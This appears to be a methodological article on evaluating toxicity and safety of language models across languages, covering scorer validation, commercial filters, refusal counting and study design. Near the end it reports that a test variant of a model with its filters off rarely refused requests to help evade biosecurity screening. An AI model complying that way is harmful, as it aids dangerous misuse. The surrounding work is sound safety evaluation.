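The closure affects a lot of research. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used the service to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested the service or compared it with other systems, and 18 were critiques. The team has archived the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can use it to compare a new scorer with the old one on those texts, but not to find out how the old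 one would have scored new model output.

Hartmann and colleagues mainly criticize the field for using one tool at every stage. Developers filtered training text with Perspective API, and researchers used its scores first as labels for detoxification methods and then to grade the resulting models. Its mistakes could therefore count as successes. Perspective API once rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, so a method that made a model avoid such sentences would have appeared to reduce toxicity. Filtering with Perspective API also removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and LGBTQ+ writing, and a later evaluation with the same tool won't detect the loss.

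According to a study cited in the review, the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations in PolygloToxicityPrompts averaged 524 characters, so the ends of many of them may not have affected the scores.

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor:

| Technical | Governance |
|---|---|
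| Reproducibility: a fixed, citable version behind each result | Independence: open source, and separate from what it evaluates |
| Validity: a clear statement of what it measures and where that stops applying | Transparency: weights, training data and rating instructions open to audit |
| Context: it considers who is speaking, to whom, and what came before | Legitimacy: affected communities help define toxicity |
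| Uncertainty: the score reflects how much people agree | Accountability: independent audits, with published fixes |
| Multilinguality: separate results for every language | Sustainability: no single funder can end it |

No existing classifier meets both of the first two technical requirements. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's own labels and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18. It also tends to rate any swear word as toxic, whatever the writer meant. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the model without changing its name, as it can with a commercial chat model. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harm, but the results depend on the definition's wording, which few people record carefully.

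Some requirements also conflict. A scorer that considers the speaker and the conversation needs more personal data, and publishing details about raters could expose them. The paper doesn't estimate what a successor would cost. For a team that needs results now, the most urgent requirements are a fixed version and separate checks in each language. The team can meet both with an open-weight scorer and its own labels.

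### Validating a scorer

A team should do this work before it compares languages, and repeat the labelling when the model's output changes substantially.

**1. Collect human labels in each language.** The texts should come from the models under study, because a scorer that works on social media posts may do worse on machine-written text. Toxic output is usually rare, so it makes sense to label more of the flagged texts, as long as the analysis allows for this. Suppose a scorer flags 500 of 10,000 outputs:

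| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 500 | 9,500 |
| Outputs labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Toxic, according to raters | 160 | 4 |
| Estimated toxic outputs in the whole group | 400 | 190 |

**2. The team calculates both error rates.** The scorer catches 400 of an estimated 590 toxic outputs, or 68%. If the team forgot to scale the sample up, it would get 160 of 164, or 98%. The scorer also wrongly flags about 100 of 9,410 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of 1.1%. Because the unflagged sample contains only four toxic texts, the true number of missed texts could be anywhere from about 70 to 480. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, with error rates around 10%, detecting a language that is ten points worse than the others takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to toxic and harmless texts.

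**3. Setting a threshold for each language.** A default threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. The team can choose thresholds that give the same false positive rate in every language, then correct for the remaining differences in sensitivity. Where there are no toxicity labels, a baseline from harmless sentences, like the one in *Omnilingual MT*, is an easy way to start, but it can't measure how many toxic texts the scorer misses. The team should choose thresholds on one set of texts and measure the error rates on another.

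**4. The test should include a second scorer trained on different labels.** Detoxify and Perspective API both rely on Jigsaw's data, so their agreement on the detoxifying texts from GPT-2 XL is weaker confirmation than it seems. Neither scorer should have filtered the model's training data or supplied the labels for detoxification. If the two scorers disagree about which language's texts are more toxic, people should judge the texts that the scorers rate differently.

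The team should use the same version of the scorer throughout. An open-weight scorer is best because the team can keep a copy. The report should give the exact version, the threshold and the date of scoring. If the scorer is a language model, the report should also include the full prompt and the sampling settings.

**6. The team should keep a fixed control set.** A few hundred texts per language, both toxic and harmless, are enough to reveal most changes in scoring. The team should rescore them each time it adds a model and compare the results text by text, because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. If the scores have changed, it should rescore every earlier output as well. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for leaderboards such as HELM. The control set is also useful with a pinned scorer, since a software update or a different setting can alter the results.

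A gap between the best and worst languages can arise by chance, even if the scorer is equally accurate in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues find that if a scorer's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, the average gap between best and worst is 9.2 points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. Shuffling the results between languages many times shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. A related check, which Shukla and colleagues call a noise floor, is to run the whole procedure without changing the language, for example by comparing English texts with English paraphrases.

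If the scorer flags toxic and harmless texts at nearly the same rate in a language, the team should stop using it for that language. Having native speakers judge a random sample of 400 outputs will give a better estimate of the toxicity rate than any correction to the scorer's results, and most teams that can pay for validation can afford it.

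## Testing commercial systems from outside

Most people use language models through commercial systems, and outsiders can test these only by sending text and reading the answers. Testers usually don't know what the developer trained the model on or what the company has added since. In Anthropic's tests, one model gave harmful answers to about 5% of harmful requests through its programming interface (API), but to only about 0.5% in its app. In a comparison of 14 recent models, closed models were safer overall than open ones, but safety dropped by about the same amount, on average, in both groups when the language changed from English to another.

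### What a company adds to a model

A company can sell one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

A toxicity result from an open-weight model might not hold for a commercial product, for at least six reasons. Each can make the product either less or more toxic than the result suggests.

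| What differs | Why the product may be less toxic | Why it may be more toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed training data | The developer filtered out toxic text | The developer bought the archive of a rowdy forum |
| Further safety training | It includes examples in Hindi | It teaches the model to obey users more closely |
| Hidden instructions | They ask for polite answers | They ask for a sarcastic persona |
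| Filters | They block toxic answers | The company relies on them instead of training, and they miss Hindi insults |
| Account settings | Users under 18 get stricter limits | An adult setting allows swearing |
| Updates | The company has fixed a fault since the test | The company has loosened a filter since the test |

A language's share of the training text was the most consistent predictor of how much English detoxification helped in that language, but customers can't look up this share for a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no breakdown by language. Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in this part of the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

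Filters can create a difference in toxicity between languages even if the model has none. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are toxic in both English and Hindi, and the company's filter catches 90% of them in English but only 30% in Hindi. Users then see toxic text in 1% of English answers and 7% of Hindi ones. Some of the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested had gaps in catch rate about this large, though on deliberately difficult sentences.

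A filter can also change which model a tester is studying. When Claude Fable 5 blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. In the rest, a careless tester could attribute Opus's text to Fable.

Fable notified users when its biology and cybersecurity filters intervened, but not when another safeguard did. That safeguard applied to some requests about developing AI, reportedly 0.03% of all queries. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that anyone who got a strange answer about AI development could now suspect interference. This safeguard was unlikely to affect a toxicity study, but a silent filter on insults would raise the same problem. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5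 shows that the company altered the safeguard within two days of launch.

A commercial system's answers can also depend on account settings. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes separate safety boundaries for users under 18, so a tester with an adult account can't assume that a teenager would get the same answers.

Companies can change a product a lot without renaming it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, after complaints that they stopped harmless requests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) covers an October update to two models that kept their names. Companies also release new versions quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than 11 weeks after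 the card for GPT-6 Astra. A study that takes a year to publish will usually describe a product that the company has already replaced.

### One model in an API and an app

An API lets a programmer send text to a model directly, with their own system prompt or none. An app adds the company's system prompt, which users usually don't see. Anthropic tested its models both ways, with single requests in seven languages. The table shows how often each model helped with a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one on a sensitive subject.

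| Model | Harmful answers: API → app | Harmless requests refused: API → app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

The app's system prompt cut the rate of harmful answers by a factor of 11 in Fable 5.1 but only 2.5 in Opus 5, which changed how the models ranked. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers most often of the four models. In the app, it nearly matched the best model, and Opus 5 was the worst. A researcher who relied on the API ranking could easily recommend the wrong model for use in the app.

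The difference was also large in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. All of Fable 5.1's responses were appropriate in 60% of conversations through the API and 94% in the app. The error margins were 14 points for the API and 7 for the app, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Anthropic ran the tests without the real-time checks and monitoring it uses in production, so neither column shows the complete product. A business that builds a chatbot through the API also writes its own system prompt, so its customers may see different results from those in either column. Anthropic encourages these businesses to include safety instructions in the prompt.

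These tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests rather than how toxic its output is, but they are good evidence that a system prompt alone can change a model's behaviour enough to matter.

Given a toxicity prompt that stops mid-sentence, a base model such as GPT-2 continues the text, whereas a chatbot treats it as a message and may comment on it or ask what the user wants. Testers can add an instruction to continue the text, but they should use the same instruction with the open model. Fable 5.1 also always reasons before it answers, and testers can't turn this off to match an open model that answers without reasoning.

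### How to count refusals

Commercial systems often refuse toxic prompts, and how a study counts refusals can change its result. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 toxic prompts to each of two systems. System A refuses 40% of them, and 90 of its 600 answers are toxic. System B refuses 5%, and 95 of its 950 answers are toxic. System A has the higher toxicity rate if the study excludes refusals (15% against 10%), but the lower rate if it counts refusals as non-toxic answers (9% against 9.5%).

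| Treatment of refusals | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero toxicity | 90 / 1,000 = 9% | 95 / 1,000 = 9.5% |
| Exclude them | 90 / 600 = 15% | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| Report them separately | 40% refused, 51% harmless, 9% toxic | 5% refused, 85.5% harmless, 9.5% toxic |

System A is slightly less toxic than B if refusals count as zero, and clearly more toxic if the researcher excludes them. Counting them as zero shows how often a user would see toxic text. Excluding them shows how toxic the system is when it does answer. If *r* is the share of prompts refused,

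$$T_{\text{all}} = (1 - r)\,T_{\text{answered}}$$

The same arithmetic can produce a false difference between languages. If 15% of a system's answers are toxic in both English and Hindi, but it refuses 40% of prompts in English and 10% in Hindi, then 9% of all English prompts and 13.5% of all Hindi prompts get a toxic answer. The Hindi figure is higher only because the system answers more of the Hindi prompts.

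The problem with excluding refusals is that a system probably refuses the harshest prompts, so the 600 that A answered are likely to be milder than the 950 that B answered. The fairest comparison uses only the prompts that both systems answered, and the researcher should report how many there are.

When there are several continuations per prompt, refusals affect toxicity probability differently from an average. Removing them doesn't change whether any continuation passed the threshold, unless the system refused every time. But each refusal leaves one fewer chance of a toxic answer. If each of ten attempts is independent, with a 40% chance of refusal and a 15% chance that an answer is toxic, the probability of at least one toxic answer is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. For a system that never refused but gave equally toxic answers, it would be about 80%.

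Refusals aren't always easy to identify. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, and its graders counted many of these responses as harmful. A simple search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted them as safe. According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), tests that only record whether a model refused also miss answers that go along with a user's dangerous premise. In languages the model handles very poorly, such tests can confuse ungrammatical answers with unsafe ones.

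It is therefore better to label each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal, an answer, a block by a filter, or unusable text. Raters can then judge toxicity separately, since even a refusal can repeat a slur. The Singlish study showed that researchers also need to report how often the system refuses harmless prompts.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can measure a system's output, its refusals and its consistency between languages. They can also run experiments on anything a customer controls. For example, a tester could send the same Hindi prompts through the API with and without an instruction to be polite, in random order, to find out whether the instruction reduces toxicity.

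Tests from outside can't explain why a commercial system's toxicity differs between languages. If Hindi answers are more toxic than English ones, the model may have seen little Hindi text, the developer may have done the safety training in English, or a filter may not recognise Hindi insults. Any of these could produce the same output, and researchers outside the company can't patch the model's neurons to find out which one did.

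Statistics can narrow the search. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to separate a model's general safety from the difficulty of each prompt and language. A simple model of this kind is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{1 - P(\text{safe})} = \theta - b_i - c_\ell - g_{i\ell}$$

where θ is the model's general level of safety, *b* is how difficult prompt *i* is in any language, *c* is how difficult language *ℓ* is for any prompt, and *g* is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. With θ at 3, *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, the model should respond safely 82% of the time. If it does so only 50% of the time, *g* is 1.5.

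Researchers can use a large *g* to choose which prompts a native speaker should read first. The translation may have made the insult harsher, or the safety training may never have covered that subject in that language. Researchers can't tell which from the statistics, because these are calculated only from the output.

### Open and closed models in the same test

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested two closed and two open models in ten languages. It used 2,800 items per language, covering 14 safety problems, including insults. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the items. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses.

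| Language | ChatGPT (closed) | PaLM-2 (closed) | LLaMA-2-Chat (open) | Vicuna (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |
| Average outside English | 15.9 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 |

All four models were less safe outside English, so the direction of the effect carried over from open to closed models. The ranking of the models changed between languages. Vicuna was safer than PaLM-2 in English and French but gave almost four times as many unsafe responses in Bengali.

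Vicuna, an open model, was at least as useful as PaLM-2, another closed model like ChatGPT, for predicting which languages ChatGPT would be least safe in. Across the nine languages other than English, ChatGPT's unsafe rates have a rank correlation of 0.63 with Vicuna's and 0.43 with PaLM-2's. Nine languages are too few to conclude much from this difference, and Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may have made the two models more alike.

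ChatGPT also judged the responses, including its own, using English translations from Google Translate. It was right in 88.5% of the 1,400 cases that people checked, so differences of a few points may come from its errors. The models are also long out of date.

A more recent test of an open model found a smaller gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It left out requests for copyrighted text, which turned out to measure ability instead of safety. The model responded unsafely to none of the remaining 75 requests in English and to 35 of the 375 (9.3%) in the other languages.

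With only 75 requests, the true English rate could still be almost 5%. The measured rate also depends on which requests are used. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses to 10.7% of the Bengali requests here, but Zhang and colleagues found that it complied with 73% on another benchmark. A company comparing its product with an open model could therefore get a flattering or an alarming result, depending on the benchmark.

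*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a broader comparison of newer models, with 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.4-mini scores the safety of each answer. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, for seven of the 14 models and for each group.

| Model | English | All four languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
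| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.03 |
| **Average of seven closed models** | **0.78** | **0.76** | **−0.02** |
| **Average of seven open models** | **0.53** | **0.50** | **−0.02** |

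The closed models are much safer on average, but the average change between languages is the same in both groups. The result holds whether or not Mistral Large is treated as open, which is debatable because its availability has varied between versions. Some open models do as well as closed ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scores higher than both Gemini models across all four languages.

The changes look smaller than the real gaps because the four-language score includes English. If *E* is the English score and *A* is the score for all four languages, the average for the other three is

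$$N = \frac{4A - E}{3}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash this is (2.12 − 0.65) / 3, or 0.49, so the real drop outside English is 0.16 instead of 0.12.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also got 1.00 in both columns, but their scores are harder to interpret. The models may be equally safe in all four languages, or the prompts may be too easy to reveal a difference. The judge could also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. The test measures safety in general, so it might not predict how often these models write insults.

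### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers often study open models because they can't study closed ones properly. The best argument for using open models is that other people can check the work. An open model stays the same, so another team can rerun a test years later, whereas a result from a commercial system may be impossible to repeat a month later. The team can also look inside an open model, or add a filter and measure its effect.

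The similar average changes in *AIR-BENCH Live* offer some support, but less than they seem to. The open models' average change is within 0.04 of the change for six of the seven closed models, but it is off by about 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only closed model with a large change. Predicting no change would have worked about as well. Testing only the open models would therefore have missed the most important case, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

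Model size is another difficulty, since university researchers tend to use small models. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a much smaller gap between better- and worse-resourced languages in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than in the 8-billion one. Small open models may therefore overstate the gap in a large commercial system. But filters that work mainly in English could make a commercial product's gap larger than that of any open model.

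Open models are reasonable for testing whether a method can work and why, but they are a poor basis for estimating how toxic a particular product is. A useful compromise is to run the full study on several open models and repeat a small part of it on the commercial system. If the effect has the same direction there, the open-model results become more credible, though the mechanism in the closed model remains unknown.

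### What developers and governments report about languages

Developers could publish much of what outsiders can't measure, but their safety reports rarely give separate results for each language. Anthropic gives more detail than most. Its tests of Fable 5.1 cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The published results combine all seven languages, so a Hindi-speaking customer can't see the Hindi score.

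The combined figure does limit how bad any one language can be. If the average over *L* equally sized groups is *A*, the lowest possible score for one group is

$$L \cdot A - (L - 1) \times 100\%$$

because the others can't score above 100%. In the app, where 99.53% of responses were harmless, no language could be below 96.7%, assuming equal numbers of prompts. The API figure of 94.67% is much less reassuring, since one language could in theory be as low as 62.7%. If six languages scored 97%, the seventh would be at about 81%. Nothing suggests that this is the case, but the combined figure can't rule it out.

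OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for images, health and users under 18, but none for languages in its chapters on safety, robustness, health and alignment. Some of the test prompts may be in languages other than English. OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it, so citations of a system card should include the date of the version used.

Most of these tests measure whether a model helps with something harmful, so a company that wants to know how often a chatbot insults people in Korean will probably have to measure that separately. Developers' results for single requests may also overstate how safe a model is in longer chats. Onuoha and colleagues cite evidence that commercial models have improved since 2023 on simple tests in lower-resource languages, but much less in long conversations.

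National AI safety institutes have begun to test models together, and some of this work covers other languages. Onuoha and colleagues describe the third international joint exercise, which included a Swahili part contributed by Kenya's institute. Native speakers reviewed the material and wrote some of it. But the exercise tested whether AI agents would assist with fraud or leak sensitive information, so a good result would not be evidence about toxic language in Swahili.

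### Access for outside researchers

Cost only modestly limits what outsiders can test. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, rerunning the test by Jain and colleagues, with 5,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, would cost up to about $20,000 if each continuation needs a separate request. A smaller study, with 500 prompts in each of five languages and five continuations per prompt, would cost about $300. The model's reasoning before each answer would add to both figures.

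Terms of use can be a bigger obstacle. Toxicity researchers deliberately send offensive prompts, and a company that monitors its users may mistake this for abuse and suspend the account. Companies also often forbid automated use of their apps, so researchers may turn to the API even when they want to know what app users see.

One proposed solution is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to suspend or sue researchers who follow published rules, such as protecting personal data and reporting serious faults to the company before publishing them. The main objection is that people who want to misuse a system could pose as researchers. Registering researchers in advance would reduce this risk, but it could let the company choose who tests its system, unless an independent body handled the applications. There is a good case for protecting toxicity studies, because most of their prompts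 are already public and the insults they collect are of little use to criminals.

Some organisations already get deeper access by agreement. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested several variants of one OpenAI model before its release. One had the full production safeguards, another lacked the separate biological filters, and a third lacked both those filters and the model's own biological safeguards.

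An early variant with its filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while variants with production safeguards refused all of them. A customer would have seen only the refusals and could not have known that they depended on the filters. SecureBio reported the problem four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

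The same arrangement would suit a toxicity study. Testers would need access to the model alone, the model with the app's system prompt, and the full product, and would run the same prompts on all three in each language. If Hindi answers were no more toxic than English ones from the model alone but were more toxic from the full product, the system prompt or the filters would be responsible. The testers should also be free to publish the result for each language, since customers would learn nothing new from a single combined score.

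## Designing a study that tests how far a result reaches

To learn whether a detoxification method works beyond the cases already tested, researchers should spend their budget on more languages and models before more prompts. Testing five languages can show that a method lowers toxicity on average, but may not show whether it would work in a sixth. In the most informative design, researchers test every chosen model in every chosen language, then check their predictions on languages and models they set aside at the start.

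### Every model in every language

In a crossed design, researchers test every model in every language. Otherwise, if they test mostly toxic models in Hindi and mostly mild ones in Spanish, Hindi will look worse even if language makes no difference. Jain and colleagues tested 62 models, for example, but compared all 17 languages only in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya 101 and the bloomz family.

A fairly large study might look like this:

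| Part of the study | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8, from at least four families | To measure how much the effect varies between models |
| Languages | 12, from several families and resource levels | To measure how much it varies between languages |
| Conditions | Each model with and without the method | To isolate the method's effect |
| Shared prompts | 300, transcreated into every language | To compare languages on the same material |
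| Local prompts | 300 per language, written by its speakers | To cover insults that the shared prompts miss |
| Continuations | 4 per prompt | To average out some of the model's randomness |
| Scorers | 2, trained on different labels | To catch results that depend on the scorer |
| Human ratings | 400 outputs per language, half from each condition | To measure and correct the scorers' errors |

That comes to 460,800 continuations and 4,800 outputs for people to rate. It assumes that someone has already inspected each language's prompts, recruited suitable raters and validated both scorers, and that the analysis counts refusals separately.

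Outside researchers usually can't retrain a commercial system, so they can include one only if customers can apply the method, for example by instructing the system to be polite. They should then give the open models the same instruction. If the method involves training, the developer has to run that part of the study.

Four continuations per prompt are reasonable for measuring average toxicity, although RealToxicityPrompts uses 25. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited repeats would cut the variance by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Expected maximum toxicity rises with the number of continuations, so keeping that number the same everywhere matters more than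 how large it is.

Miller also recommends comparing two conditions question by question. If the scores with and without the method have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without requiring more data.

Two scorers that agree can still share a bias, which is the main reason to keep the human ratings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. The simulated language models agreed with the human raters by every usual measure, but gave longer answers higher scores than people did. Kishore had built this bias into the data, and only a direct check for length revealed it. A toxicity study needs the same check, because detoxification often changes the length of a model's answers.

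### Splitting the effect into parts

Let *y* be the change in toxicity that the method causes in one language ℓ and one model *m*, so that a negative number is an improvement. The standard way to describe the whole grid of results is

$$y_{\ell m} = \mu + L_\ell + M_m + I_{\ell m} + \varepsilon_{\ell m}$$

- μ is the overall effect, averaged over all languages and models of the kind in the study.
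- *L* is how much the effect in this language differs from that average, whatever the model.
- *M* is how much the effect in this model differs from it, whatever the language.
- *I* is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to this model in this language.
- ε is error, which includes chance in the choice of prompts and in the model's output.

Suppose the overall effect is −0.20, and the method works 0.05 less well in Hindi and 0.03 less well in a certain model. We would then expect an effect of −0.12 for that model in Hindi. If the measured effect is −0.09, the 0.03 difference is interaction, error or both. Researchers can separate the two by repeating the measurement with new prompts, since only the interaction should recur.

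The interaction deserves attention because an average can hide it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested whether models judge moral dilemmas differently when the story is in Chinese instead of English. The average effect of the story's language was close to zero and not statistically significant, because some models judged the Chinese stories more leniently and others judged them more harshly.

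Safety results also show large interactions between model and language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested 61 configurations of closed models with harmful requests in ten languages. Most failed more often in at least one other language than in English, but 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. The configurations are different sampling settings of 16 base models from five families, so they aren't independent, which is one reason the pattern is so uniform within Grok.

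The model mattered more than the language in *RedVox* (2026), a safety test of speech models. The odds of a harmful response were 30 times higher for one model than for another, and the differences between languages were smaller. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar equation to the scores of seven open models on tests of knowledge and reasoning in about 60 languages. Languages typically differed by eight or nine percentage points. Even after the team accounted for script, language family and several other features, the equation's predictions for particular pairings of model and language were still off by four or five points.

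These studies all measured models' capability or safety, and the effect of a detoxification method could vary more or less than those measurements did. A team planning a large study should therefore run a pilot to get a rough estimate of how much the effect varies.

### Languages and models as samples

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", where "language" means the words and sentences in an experiment. Suppose people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words, but it can't show that people read nouns in general faster, because they might have read another 20 nouns more slowly. The words are a sample, just as the people are, so the analysis has to allow for variation in both.

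Analyses that treat only the people or only the words as a sample can produce many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the true difference was zero. In extreme cases, these analyses gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should, so a test meant to give them 5% of the time could give them half the time. According to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Clark's criticism had a profound effect on how researchers analysed experiments on language and memory.

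Toxicity studies risk the same mistake with languages and models. Ten thousand prompts in each of five languages give a precise result for those languages, but for a claim about languages in general, the sample size is closer to five than to 50,000.

Under generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, researchers decide before the study starts which other conditions would have been equally acceptable. Anything that could have been different, such as the language, model, scorer or wording, is a possible source of error. In Kishore's simulated data, one model with one set of instructions gave nearly the same ratings every time, with an agreement of 0.93. But the generalisability coefficient, the share of the variation in ratings that would remain after a change of model and instructions, was only 0.74. Running the same setup five times raised it to 0.78. Using four ratings,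 from two models given two sets of instructions each, raised it to 0.88.

Sometimes the models or languages tested are the only ones of interest, and treating them as a sample isn't right. A company choosing between three products needs to know about those three, and a company that sells a chatbot in eight languages can test all eight. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as a sample and the models as fixed. The results will look more precise because the question is narrower. When Kishore treated the three models in the example as fixed, the coefficient for the full design rose from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data.

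### Five languages or twenty?

An invented example shows how much the number of languages matters. A method lowers toxicity by 0.20 on average in one model. The true effect varies between languages with a standard deviation (σ_L) of 0.08, and the estimate for each language has a standard error (*s*) of 0.01. With *n* languages, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2 + s^2}{n}}$$

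For five languages this is √(0.0065 / 5), or 0.0361. Using about four times as many prompts would halve the noise within each language but lower this figure only to 0.0358. Using 20 languages instead lowers it to 0.018.

| | 5 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| The same with half the noise in each language | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average effect | −0.30 to −0.10 | −0.24 to −0.16 |
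| 95% prediction interval for a new language | −0.44 to +0.04 | −0.37 to −0.03 |

The gap between 0.08 and 0.01 is realistic. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured how well four models answered questions in 12 languages. On a 100-point scale, scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across languages, but rerunning the test in the same language changed them by only about one point.

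They also looked at how a comparison between models changes when the choice of languages varies. In a test of finding names in text, one model beat another by 0.79 points over 61 datasets, a statistically significant difference of 2.4 standard errors. When they repeatedly drew ten of the datasets at random, the difference was only 1.15 standard errors. Part of this drop comes from using fewer datasets, but a user who works in ten languages faces that same uncertainty.

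The number of models matters in the same way. For *n* languages crossed with *k* models, the variance of the overall effect is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_I^2 + s^2}{nk}$$

where σ_M and σ_I are the standard deviations of the model and interaction terms. Suppose these are 0.06 and 0.05, and the team can afford 60 combinations of language and model. Twenty languages in three models give a standard error of 0.040, and so do five languages in 12 models. Ten languages in six models give 0.036. An even split is best here because the effect varies about as much between models as between languages.

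Both formulas assume that the languages and models are independent of one another, which related ones aren't. Survey researchers adjust for this with the design effect. If every family contributes *v* languages and the effects within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (v - 1)\rho$$

If a study samples four languages from each of five families, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The twenty languages then provide about as much information as eight unrelated ones.

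In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. Scores in a toxicity study would also vary more if its 300 local prompts came from ten forum threads instead of 300 different threads. Translations of the same question are related too. On a test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error nearly doubled when the analysis grouped the ten versions of each question.

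Standard corrections for grouping work badly with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) puts the false-positive rate at 8% to 12%, instead of 5%, when researchers compare panels of 11 to 20 models. But ignoring the groups makes confidence intervals too narrow, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) points out for languages and model families. A team with three models should probably treat them as fixed and limit its claim to those three.

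### Predicting the effect in a new language

The confidence interval in the table is about the average over all languages of this kind. Somebody about to use the method in Tamil needs the prediction interval, which is about one new language:

$$\bar{y} \pm t_{n-1}\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here *t* is a multiplier that accounts for estimating σ_L from only *n* languages. It is 2.78 for five languages and 2.09 for 20. With five, the interval is −0.20 ± 2.78 × 0.088, or −0.44 to +0.04, so the study can't rule out, at the usual standard, that the method raises toxicity in the new language, though the chance of that is only about 4%. With 20 languages, the whole interval is below zero.

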